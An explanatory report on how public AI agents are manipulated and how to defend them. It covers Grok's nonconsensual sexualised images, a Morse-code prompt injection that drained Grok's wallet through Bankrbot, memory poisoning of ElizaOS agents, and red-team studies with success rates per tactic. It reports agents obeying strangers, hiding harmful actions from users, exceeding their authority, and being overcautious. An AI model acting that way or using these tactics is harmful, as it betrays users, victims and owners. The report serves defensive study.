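
The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, made a broader estimate that included men and children and counted people in underwear or swimwear. Grok made 4.6 million images between 29 December and 8 January, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), and the Center examined a random sample of 20,000 of them. About 65% were sexualised, which implies roughly three million in total. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

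Users still learned from one another. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin sampled about 500 posts from people prompting Grok, the Guardian reported. Nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, and users coached one another on prompts. Each public picture also showed other users that Grok would comply.

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. A fee can deter many casual attackers, even if it wouldn't deter a determined one. However, The Star reported that people without subscriptions could still edit images.

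The following week, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X barred the account from putting real people in revealing clothing for any user, anywhere, while Grok itself would block such images only where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

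Limiting the number of requests per account would probably have done little here, because a single request could still harm someone. Each request was objectionable by itself, so X could have refused all of them without detecting a crowd.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom published an update on the Grok investigation in October.

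### Letting the audience vote

An operator could let the audience vote instead of letting the loudest viewers decide. Suppose the charity stream offers three songs and the operator's program counts one vote per account. A viewer who posts the same demand fifty times still gets only one vote. The program can give the model only the result, so the model never reads the repeated demands that might have swayed it.

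This protection disappears if the agent counts the votes itself. During the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius held a vote on a name for its new manager. An employee, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague next proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had become the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to restore Seymour to the role.

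A proper count would have exposed the invented votes, but it wouldn't show whether each account belongs to a different person. A small group can decide a close vote. Suppose n honest viewers choose independently between two songs with equal probability. The gap between the two totals has a standard deviation of √n, so m extra votes for one song make it win with a probability of about Φ(m/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 400 honest voters, 20 fake accounts win about 84% of the time and 40 win about 98%. The attacker needs more accounts if viewers strongly prefer the other song, and fewer if most viewers don't vote.

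Whoever writes the options also has a lot of power. If viewers can add their own, a bloc can add a harmful one and then vote for it. A fixed list from the operator prevents this, but it removes some of the spontaneity that viewers come for.

Even an honest vote only shows what the voters want. Most people in the Trinity College sample wanted Grok to edit the photographs and would presumably have voted for it, but the women in them had never agreed to a vote.

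## How have strangers talked agents into giving away money?

An agent should pay out money only when someone with authority over that money wants it to. Some thieves make their own words look like an order from such a person. Other people ask for the money and get it because the operator lets the agent decide who receives it.

### Grok translates a payment order

Bankrbot is a bot on X that carries out cryptocurrency orders written in plain language. On 4 May 2026, it sent a stranger 3 billion DebtReliefBot (DRB) joke tokens from a wallet linked to Grok's account. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

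CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft in four steps. The attacker noticed that Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club Membership, a token that expanded what Bankr let the wallet do. The attacker then posted a message on X with a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok translated the instruction into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens.

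The attacker deleted the original post, so CryptoSlate had to rely on what other users wrote about it. The details of the disguise are therefore less certain than the payment, which anyone can look up on the Base blockchain.

Grok seems to have done little more than translate a message when asked. A court interpreter who says "I will pay you tomorrow" hasn't promised to pay anyone. But Bankrbot had only a sentence and an account name, and neither showed that Grok was translating someone else's words.

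Every X account that interacts with Bankr automatically gets a wallet, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet, according to a company statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. This works for a person who writes all their own posts, but it fails for Grok because any X user can get Grok to publish a sentence by asking for it. Bankrbot did check which account the order came from, but that check couldn't show whether a stranger had supplied the words.

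### Where the membership came from, and what came back

Most accounts say the attacker gave Grok's wallet the membership. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* attributes the explanation of the gift to an X user called Jeremybtc. MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026), a republished news report, adds that the wallet had little ability to make transfers without the membership. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) describes the gift only as reported.

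| Account | How the wallet got the membership | How much came back |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoSlate | The attacker found it already there | 80%, according to Bankr's developer |
| BeInCrypto | The attacker gave it | 80%, according to Bankr, with the rest in dispute |
| John | The attacker gave it | Most |
| MEXC | The attacker gave it | All, in other cryptocurrencies |
| AI Incident Database | The attacker reportedly gave it | Unspecified; linked funds returned or converted |

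These versions conflict less than they seem to. In all of them, the membership was in the wallet before the Morse code message, and an attacker who had sent the membership would also have known it was there. Grok wrote on X that the attack came after its wallet received the membership. That supports the order of events but doesn't identify the sender, and Grok may have been repeating other users' posts. The attacker probably sent the membership, but none of the five accounts cites the blockchain record, which should show the address it came from.

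If so, the attacker widened the wallet's powers without anyone's permission, since owners usually can't stop strangers from sending tokens to their wallets. Bankr could have prevented this by requiring the owner to accept a membership before it took effect.

Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said 80% of the money was returned, which makes that the best-supported figure. AMBCrypto gave a range of 80% to 88% and warned that nobody had fully verified it. At the reported valuations, the unreturned 20% was worth $30,000 to $40,000. The attacker had already sold the DRB, so the repayment came in ether and USDC, a token pegged to the dollar.

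The attacker doesn't seem to have returned the money voluntarily. According to BeInCrypto, the DRB Task Force, which disputed Bankr's version of events, said he offered the 80% only after the token's community had identified him.

### The warning in 2025

Bankrbot had treated Grok's replies as orders before, though no earlier theft of this kind appears in the reports. In March 2025 an X user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token, and Bankrbot acted on Grok's answer and created the token, DRB. Coinlive reported that Bankrbot accidentally created 17 tokens in this way, and that DRB's total market value briefly passed $40 million.

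OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) classes one news report of the episode as background information because the report described no harm. The 2025 mistake earned Grok's wallet a share of every DRB trade, and ForkLog put those earnings at more than $500,000. It also created the token that the attacker took from the wallet in 2026.

Bankr responded in 2025 by making its bot ignore Grok. Its founder explained that Grok "was not designed to responsibly manage its own wallet". After the theft, 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the bot had blocked Grok's replies to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another, but that a rewrite had dropped the block. This was presumably the 2025 block, although the founder gave a different reason for it at the time.

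That check would have stopped the theft, however the attacker disguised the message. But an attacker could get around it by using another account that repeats strangers' words. Asking the wallet's owner to confirm the payment would be a broader defence, but 0xDeployer said nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so it isn't clear who would have answered.

Bankr has since restored a stronger block on Grok. It also offers optional controls, including a setting that stops the bot from acting on replies on X, but these do little for a wallet that nobody manages.

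### Lobstar Wilde's generosity

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away a sum that was even larger on paper, to someone who had asked for about $320. Its operator, an OpenAI employee named Nik Pash, explained the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

Pash gave the agent an X account, trading tools and a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL. He writes that he told it to be itself and have fun. ForkLog (2026) reports that he also told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply, along with the fees from trading it.

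The agent developed a habit of helping people who begged for money in its replies. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send it to them, and mock them in public, which Pash enjoyed.

The agent's conversation then became unusable because one tool call contained a name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed, and the provider rejected every further request. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old chats. It relearnt its habit of giving, but not that it already owned about 52 million LOBSTAR, which it had never saved to a file. The software normally prompts an agent to save important information before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step.

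On 22 February, an X user called treasure David asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook its entire balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it.

The plea explains only about the first $320. More than 99% of the value the agent sent came from misreading its own balance. The agent had full authority to make gifts, and this one fitted a habit its operator liked, so nobody had to forge an order. It isn't clear that pity played a part. HODL FM quotes the agent as replying that it would laugh if the uncle died, and the story may just have cued a routine the agent had recently read about.

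ForkLog also reports another theory, from an X user called Branch, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread the raw number that the trading software returned and sent 52.439 million. A thousandth of the holding was worth between $250 and $450, close to what treasure David had asked for, so an error of three decimal places looks plausible.

But such a slip would have emptied the wallet only if the number of tokens the agent meant to send had the same digits as its balance. Pash's explanation doesn't depend on that coincidence, and he could read the agent's logs. That makes his version more convincing, even though he isn't a neutral source on his own mistake.

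The size of the loss depends on how the tokens are valued. The agent wrote that it had given away a quarter of a million dollars. TokenPost calculated $441,788 from blockchain data, and Pash estimated roughly $450,000. These figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price that no seller could have got for so many at once. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of TokenPost's figure. After the price later recovered, the same tokens would have been worth almost $550,000.

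Some people suspected a publicity stunt. LOBSTAR's price rose 32% (Godbole, 2026, *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*). The recipient had also moved the proceeds to an address that already held significant funds. By the end of the weekend, the agent's wallet held over $300,000, partly from trading fees the publicity had generated.

None of this proves that Pash staged the gift. He would have profited from the attention even if it was a real mistake, and an ordinary recipient might well move money to a wallet they already used. But he had a motive, and the main explanation of the error comes from him.

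If the error was real, a program could have prevented nearly all of the loss by refusing any transfer worth much more than the $320 or so the agent had decided to give. Pash mentions the simpler habit of checking the balance before and after a purchase. A fixed cap on each gift would also have worked, without depending on the agent to remember anything.

### The café in Stockholm

Pash was happy for Lobstar Wilde to give money away, but Andon Labs, the company behind the radio stations and Claudius's shop, wanted its next agent to make money. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes Mona negotiating with suppliers, hiring two baristas and managing purchases.

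While running on its first model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mona granted discounts and took on costs after single unsolicited emails. The senders didn't need to impersonate Andon Labs, because Mona already had the authority to agree. Mona treated a stranger's email as sufficient reason to spend, when it should have treated it only as a proposal.

Other strangers' proposals were good for the café. One customer who wanted to give away coffee paid $952, or $3.17 each, for 300 codes that people could exchange for a cup. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The two payments made up 27% of the $4,659 the café reported taking in during its first two weeks, if that figure includes both.

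Good and bad deals can look much the same at first, since both begin with a stranger writing in to ask for special terms. Mona could tell them apart only by comparing what the café would give up with what it would get. A program that knew the cost of each item could make that comparison and reject any offer that fell short. Claudius similarly did better once it had to research costs before quoting a price.

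Much of the café's waste had nothing to do with strangers. PYMNTS reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, which led to expensive emergency orders. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the 120 eggs Mona bought for a café with no stove and the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes intended for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

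An operator who sees only the bank balance can't tell whether the money went to generous discounts, bad orders or ordinary start-up costs, and might blame the wrong one. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700 and less than $5,000 left from the original budget. Start-up costs may explain some of the spending, since a $13,000 deposit was among the first items on Mona's task list.

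After the café switched to GPT-5.5, Mona was sometimes too cautious. Rejecting every unusual proposal would prevent bad discounts, but it would also mean turning down the $952 coffee order. Mona would have avoided buying the eggs by checking stock and equipment before each order, not by being more suspicious of strangers.

### False memories

Lobstar Wilde went wrong because what it read about its past left out a fact. An attacker can also insert false information into what an agent reads about its past, which is called memory poisoning. The thief can then steal money when someone else makes an honest request.

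Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), mostly at Princeton University, demonstrated this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*. They used ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that handle cryptocurrency and talk to people on several platforms. Their agent kept one history across platforms, so a conversation on one could influence what it did on another.

The attacker first sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service, written to look like a record of earlier instructions to send transfers to the attacker's address. The agent stored the message. Later, when a different user asked the agent on X to send cryptocurrency to another address, it retrieved the message along with the rest of its history, treated it as a standing rule, and sent the money to the attacker.

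The second user was authorized to order a payment and made an honest request, so a filter that examined only the messages on X would have found nothing wrong. The harmful text was on Discord, and it didn't have to cause any visible action there when it was posted. The attack on Microsoft's Copilot described earlier also used memory to outlast a conversation, but in this attack the memory carried over from one person's conversation to another's.

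The researchers then built CrAIBench, a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks, such as transfers and trades, and more than 500 attacks. Models were much more vulnerable to planted memories than to instructions injected into the prompt. Adding security warnings to the prompt didn't solve the problem. Training the model further worked better and preserved its usefulness on single-step tasks.

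One plausible reason is that a model may be less likely to reject a record stored in its own history, which appears to have been accepted already, than a new instruction from a stranger. The team staged these attacks itself on the models of the time, so the results show that the method works but not how often thieves use it.

The simplest check is to compare the address in the transfer with the one the user gave. If they differ, the program stops the payment, whatever the agent's memory contains. Keeping each user's memories separate would also help, but it would make an agent that learns from its whole audience less useful.

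### Permission that a program can read

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a stricter version of this comparison in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). A user's approval covers one action in one session, with exactly the inputs the user saw. Approval to email Alice, for instance, doesn't extend to a different recipient or a changed message. Applied to payments, the same rule would expose a transfer that a false memory had redirected.

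Their system reviews an agent's actions afterwards for broken promises, such as a payment to someone outside an approved list. On three benchmarks, it caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and other security details as structured data, that figure rose to 79.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

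Many of the missed violations involved permissions or other facts that existed only in conversation. Bankrbot had the same problem because its only evidence of permission was a sentence in a public reply.

An operator can check payments against a list of approved recipients without interpreting the conversation. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested such a list with two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model. Each operated a wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. The paper reports that the models ignored or declined most of these instructions, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge, a service that supposedly moved tokens between blockchains. The list blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, two other checks that relied on a language model's judgement let the deposit through.

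Each model tried each task only once, and the researchers had told the models they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful. The result still illustrates why a fixed list is useful, because it doesn't matter how convincing a fake bridge looks if its address isn't on the list.

Such a list would probably have stopped the Grok theft and the redirected ElizaOS transfer. It would work badly for Lobstar Wilde, because its act was paying strangers. An operator who wants that kind of show can limit the size of each gift but can't know in advance who will receive it.

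### Who bears the loss

Victims have few reliable ways to get their money back. Most of the money taken from Grok's wallet was recovered, apparently because people identified the thief. Nothing in the reports suggests that treasure David returned anything, and he hadn't broken into a wallet or forged an order. Suing the model's developer may not help much either, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions (Hua et al.).

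The proposed alternative is a kind of insurance. The company that provides an agent promises that the agent will not break certain rules, and deposits money to back each promise. Someone who spots a violation posts a bond and files a claim. An independent verifier checks the record, and the deposit pays out a fixed sum if the agent broke the rule. The company also loses the claim if it fails to produce the record within three days.

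If an agent promises compensation for breaking a rule, strangers have an incentive to trick it into breaking the rule and then claim the money. Hua and colleagues accept such claims because they think an agent should keep its promises even when someone is trying to manipulate it. To limit losses, they allow at most one payout per promise in each session.

Only a person registered in advance can claim, which gives operators a way to avoid the problem. A charity that rents its livestream host from another company could register itself but not its viewers. A viewer who tricked the host would then be unable to claim, while the charity could recover part of its loss.

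## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. To calculate one, testers must decide what counts as an attempt, what counts as success and which attacks to try. These choices can affect the rate as much as the model does. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, has at least six published rates.

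| What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Attempts in a public competition that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Competition scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35.1% |
| Attacks that had beaten some model in the competition, tried again on this one | 2.5% |
| Successes in a benchmark of strong attacks, with one try | 4.7% |
| The same benchmark, with ten tries | 33.6% |
| The same benchmark, with 100 tries | 63% |

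*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the competition figures, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the benchmark figures. The security company Gray Swan was responsible for both the competition and the benchmark.

The rates are compatible. Almost every attempt in the competition failed, but people kept trying and eventually got through in 13 of 37 scenarios. An operator who expects a few casual pranks can learn more from the 0.5%, but one whose agent guards a large sum of money needs to know whether anyone will ever get through, so the 63% is a better guide.

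If each try had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of succeeding within 100 tries would be 99%, not 63%. Some of the attacks probably had little chance of working, however many tries the testers allowed.

### A competition with 464 attackers

Gray Swan published the competition's results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

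In one scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker controlled a comment on the product page, which the assistant read during the task. The attack succeeded only if the assistant posted a one-star review and told the user that it had posted the five-star review. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid it from the user.

Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply, and submit the attempt for judging only if it looked promising. Dziemian and colleagues divided the number of successes by all attempts, submitted or not, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by only the 67,634 submitted attempts would give 12.8%.

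Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%. Kimi K2 followed at 4.8%, and the three Claude models ranged from 0.5% to 1.3%. Anthropic, whose model did best, had proposed the competition and advised on its design. However, the website hid the models' names from participants, so they couldn't knowingly favor one.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to resistance to attack, and the relationship could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but different attack success rates. The researchers think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

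The competition's success rates are in one respect too low for a public agent, because they exclude harmful actions that the model's reply failed to conceal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but nearly half of those weren't counted as successes, mainly for this reason. An AI livestream host that insults someone does harm even if it then explains that a viewer told it to.

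In other respects the rates are too high, because a viewer attacking a real host would usually know less and face more defences. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to turn off any filters around their models.

### Practice and copying

Skill varied widely among the participants. The 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks telling the agent it was inside a simulation. These worked in 21 scenarios against nine models.

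The researchers also took 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one on every model. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that works on a strong model is therefore likely to work on many others, but an attacker who practises on a weak model at home may learn little about how to attack a strong one.

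Newer models did better in this test. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the attackers had never practised on Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison probably makes it look more resistant than it is.

### Which tactics worked

Dziemian and colleagues had language models label the tactics used in each attempt. The table lists some of the 27 tactics, including those most relevant to a live audience.

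| Tactic | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting fake reasoning for the agent to continue | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Promising a reward or threatening punishment | 6,575 | 4.0% |
| Presenting the task as a game or simulation | 9,263 | 3.7% |
| Repeating the instruction within the attack | 2,297 | 3.5% |
| Claiming that other people approve | 15,137 | 3.5% |
| Posing as the user or someone in authority | 111,270 | 3.4% |
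| Claiming that the matter is urgent | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Redefining words | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| Appealing to emotion or friendship | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Most of the rates are close together, and the model made a much bigger difference than the tactic. The average attempt combined four tactics, so the table can't show how much each contributed. Redefining words did poorly here, even though it helped to beat Freysa, the agent guarding prize money. It may work only when an attacker can give an agent's particular tools a believable new meaning.

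The low rate for emotional appeals is weak evidence that agents resist sad stories. It rests on about 18 successes, and the published example is a chatty message from a supposed colleague who offers to buy drinks on Friday, rather than a plea to a charity's agent to help a sick relative. The rewards were only promises, often of points or good ratings, so the 4.0% doesn't measure the effect of a real donation.

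### Strangers in the group chat

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran a test in May under conditions closer to those a public agent faces. They used OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer and its owner's accounts. Their agent had real email, a web browser, a small cryptocurrency wallet, and accounts on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, all set up for the test.

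Each attack tried to make the agent send out files about the owner's wallet, switch off the computer's firewall, run an untrusted program, forward a summary of private emails, or transfer cryptocurrency. The researchers delivered the attacks through different channels, making 169 cases for each of five models.

| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
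|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| File on the computer | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code from a public repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group-chat attacks were the simplest, and all 75 attempts succeeded. The attacker joined a group that included the agent, mentioned it by name and asked for what they wanted. They had never been approved as a user and couldn't message the agent privately.

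Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in OpenClaw's code and found that it labelled every message from the group as coming from the user, the same label it gave the owner's messages. It labelled emails, files and web pages as tool results. The model therefore had little indication that the person asking for a transfer had no right to one.

They inferred this cause from the code and didn't test whether relabeling the messages would stop the attacks. Better labels alone might not be enough, since Ye and colleagues found that how text sounds influences models more than how it is labeled. But the explanation fits the table well, because the models differed widely on emails and files and not at all in the group chat.

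The overall rates depend heavily on how many cases each channel contributed. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures, 15 were in the group chat. Excluding those 15 cases would lower its rate from 10.7% to 1.9%, while weighting the five channels equally would raise it to 30.4%. For an operator whose agent works only in a group chat, the relevant rate is in the first row, not the total.

The 100% result shows that even an agent with a strong model can fail badly when its program treats a stranger as the owner. It doesn't mean that every livestream host will obey every viewer. The tested agents were personal assistants with full access to a computer, and their software was set to accept messages from anyone in the group. Each group-chat case also ran only once per model, with one simple message for each goal.

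### Agents with owners and visitors

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty AI researchers interact more freely with autonomous agents in a live laboratory for two weeks. The researchers sometimes talked with the agents normally and sometimes tried to cause trouble. The agents had owners, lasting memory, email accounts, a chat server and control of their own computers.

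The agents often did what visitors asked without checking whether their owners would want it. One refused to give a visitor the social security number in an email, but agreed to forward the whole email with the number still in it.

Another researcher impersonated an owner by copying the owner's display name. The agent noticed the different account in the channel where it had already talked with the owner. In a new private channel, where it couldn't see that earlier conversation, it accepted the name without checking the account and followed an order to delete its own files.

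Visitors also wasted the agents' resources. Two agents told to pass messages to each other kept going for days.

The agents did refuse to spread encoded instructions to other agents, forge the sender of an email, or directly alter data they had permission only to read. These requests looked suspicious, whereas forwarding an email is ordinary work. The study collected individual cases, so it can't be used to estimate what share of such attempts would succeed.

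### What developers report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's results have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 tries, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two other Claude models, were 2.6% and 2.8%.

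In a separate test of agents that browse the web, no attack on Opus 5 worked in any of 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.3% (with 95% confidence, since 0.977^129 is about 0.05). Real attackers also look for scenarios where their attacks work instead of picking them at random.

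The software around a model can also change the result. Attackers hijacked an earlier version of Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time when it ran without its safeguards, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. Operators who run the same model in their own software may not get the same protection.

OpenAI reports separate figures for direct and indirect attacks. In the October results, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about 287 in 10,000 indirect attacks. The earlier GPT-5.6 also had few failures in direct chat and more when attacks came through tools or outside content (TechRepublic, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*).

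The 99.99% figure comes from OpenAI's direct test, which covers messages that try to override higher-ranking instructions. Viewers write directly to a livestream host, but the figure may not apply to them if the operator's program gives them too much authority. A model can then follow the order of authority perfectly and still obey the wrong person. In the LivePI group chat, for example, strangers had no need to override anything because the program had already given them the user's place.

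GPT-6 Sol's figures also can't be ranked against Opus 5's, because the tests used different attacks and different rules. GPT-6 Sol had a 2.87% failure rate on OpenAI's indirect attacks, while Opus 5 had a 2.0% rate after 15 tries on Gray Swan's.

Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models by mid-2026, according to a VentureBeat comparison, while Anthropic had published results for four kinds of agent and OpenAI for one. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. That could mean that the model is hard to attack, or that few benchmarks have tested it. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses that others missed.

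Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the figures above describe slightly older models. Resistance has mostly improved over time. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for Fable 5.2's predecessor, says that resistance to indirect injection had improved again.

Chen and colleagues found in tests on browsing agents that attackers who adapt can still succeed much more often than in these figures. Many people in a live audience will also adapt when their first approach fails.

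### From success rates to incidents

How often an agent misbehaves depends on both the attack success rate and the number of attacks. Suppose the charity's host receives 5,000 messages a day and ten of them are serious attacks. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, the host will fail about once every 20 days. At 8.5%, it will fail about six times a week.

The number of attacks is harder to estimate. The instructions Palo Alto Networks found on web pages show that people plant injections outside laboratories, but not how many a particular agent will encounter. A small shop's agent might go months without a serious attempt. An agent that becomes famous for falling for a trick, as the Remoteli.io bot did, might get hundreds in a day.

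The harm from a successful attack depends on the agent's tools, so attacks can succeed equally often against two agents and cause very different losses.

### Requests, payments and crowds

In most of these tests, the attacker hides a command in material that an agent reads while working for one user. But viewers of a public agent often ask openly for favours, attach money to their requests, and press the same demand as a group over several hours.

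The competition allowed the attacker one message and the agent one turn, so attackers couldn't build up to a request gradually or wear the agent down. Its fake endorsements came from one attacker using several names. LivePI's group chat included open requests, but each came from one stranger and nobody paid. *Agents of Chaos* came closest to a real audience, but it had only twenty visitors, all AI researchers.

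Studies of persuasion and conformity cover some of these pressures, including small first requests and false majorities, but they mostly measured what models wrote, without giving the models a wallet or a live audience. Multiplying a persuasion rate from one study by an injection rate from another would not give a valid estimate of the risk to a livestream.

The ranking of models may carry over better than their attack success rates. A Claude Opus model had the lowest overall rate in both the competition and LivePI, and a Gemini Pro model had the highest, although the tests used different versions and different attacks. An operator can reasonably give the ranking some weight when choosing a model. But the choice won't help much if the program labels every viewer as the owner, since all five models in LivePI failed equally in the group chat.

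An operator can get a more useful figure by testing the actual agent, with its tools and system prompt, through the channels its audience will use. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the operator can be about 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. The figure applies only to attackers like the testers, and a viewer may try something the testers didn't think of.

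## How far can the model itself be made to resist?

An operator can't stop a public agent's model from reading what strangers write, but can try to make it less likely to follow their instructions. The easiest way is to change the text the model reads. Changing the model itself is the most thorough defence, but usually only its developer can do that.

### Warnings, repetition and markers

The simplest defence is a warning in the system prompt. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested one by telling GPT-4o that malicious users might try to change its instructions. When attackers told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, the warning cut their success rate from 38.6% to 1.6%. When they just stated what they wanted, the rate fell only from 34.4% to 28.6%. The warning seems to have worked mainly on attacks that matched its description.

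Sandwiching means repeating the trusted instruction after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the trusted instruction last. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email and booking travel, this cut the success rate of one strong attack from 42.5% to 18.9%. It didn't make GPT-4o less useful when there was no attack. The model completed 82.5% of the tasks with the defence and 81.4% without it. A livestream host's program could repeat the operator's rules after each batch of chat.

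The program can also put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. This lowered the same attack's success rate to 30.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, to 77.3%. An attacker who learns which markers the program uses can type the closing marker early and write the rest of the message as if it came from the operator.

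### Random markers

Zhilong Wang and colleagues, who also described prompt assembling, try to make the markers unpredictable. For each message, their program picks a pair of markers at random from a list, puts the message between them, and tells the model which pair it used. An attacker has to guess the pair to fake the end of the message.

With n pairs, the guess is right with probability 1/n. A wrong guess may still work, because models sometimes obey text that is plainly inside the markers. If that happens with average probability q, the attack succeeds with probability

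1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × q.

With 100 pairs and a q of 5%, this comes to 5.95%. Adding more pairs shrinks only the first term, so the researchers also had a language model vary the markers that worked best. Long rows of plain symbols with labels such as "BEGIN" worked better than short symbols and emoji.

In one test, between 1.8% and 8.2% of 1,200 attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and the defence added only 0.06 milliseconds per request. But the models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and the attacks came from earlier research. The agent only had to summarise text, and its system prompt told it to ignore all instructions in the user's message, which a livestream host can't do.

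### Filters

A detector is a separate, usually small model that reads incoming text first and blocks anything it classifies as an injection. Detectors can also block a lot of harmless text. With the detector DataSentinel, GPT-4o completed only 36.6% of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody was attacking.

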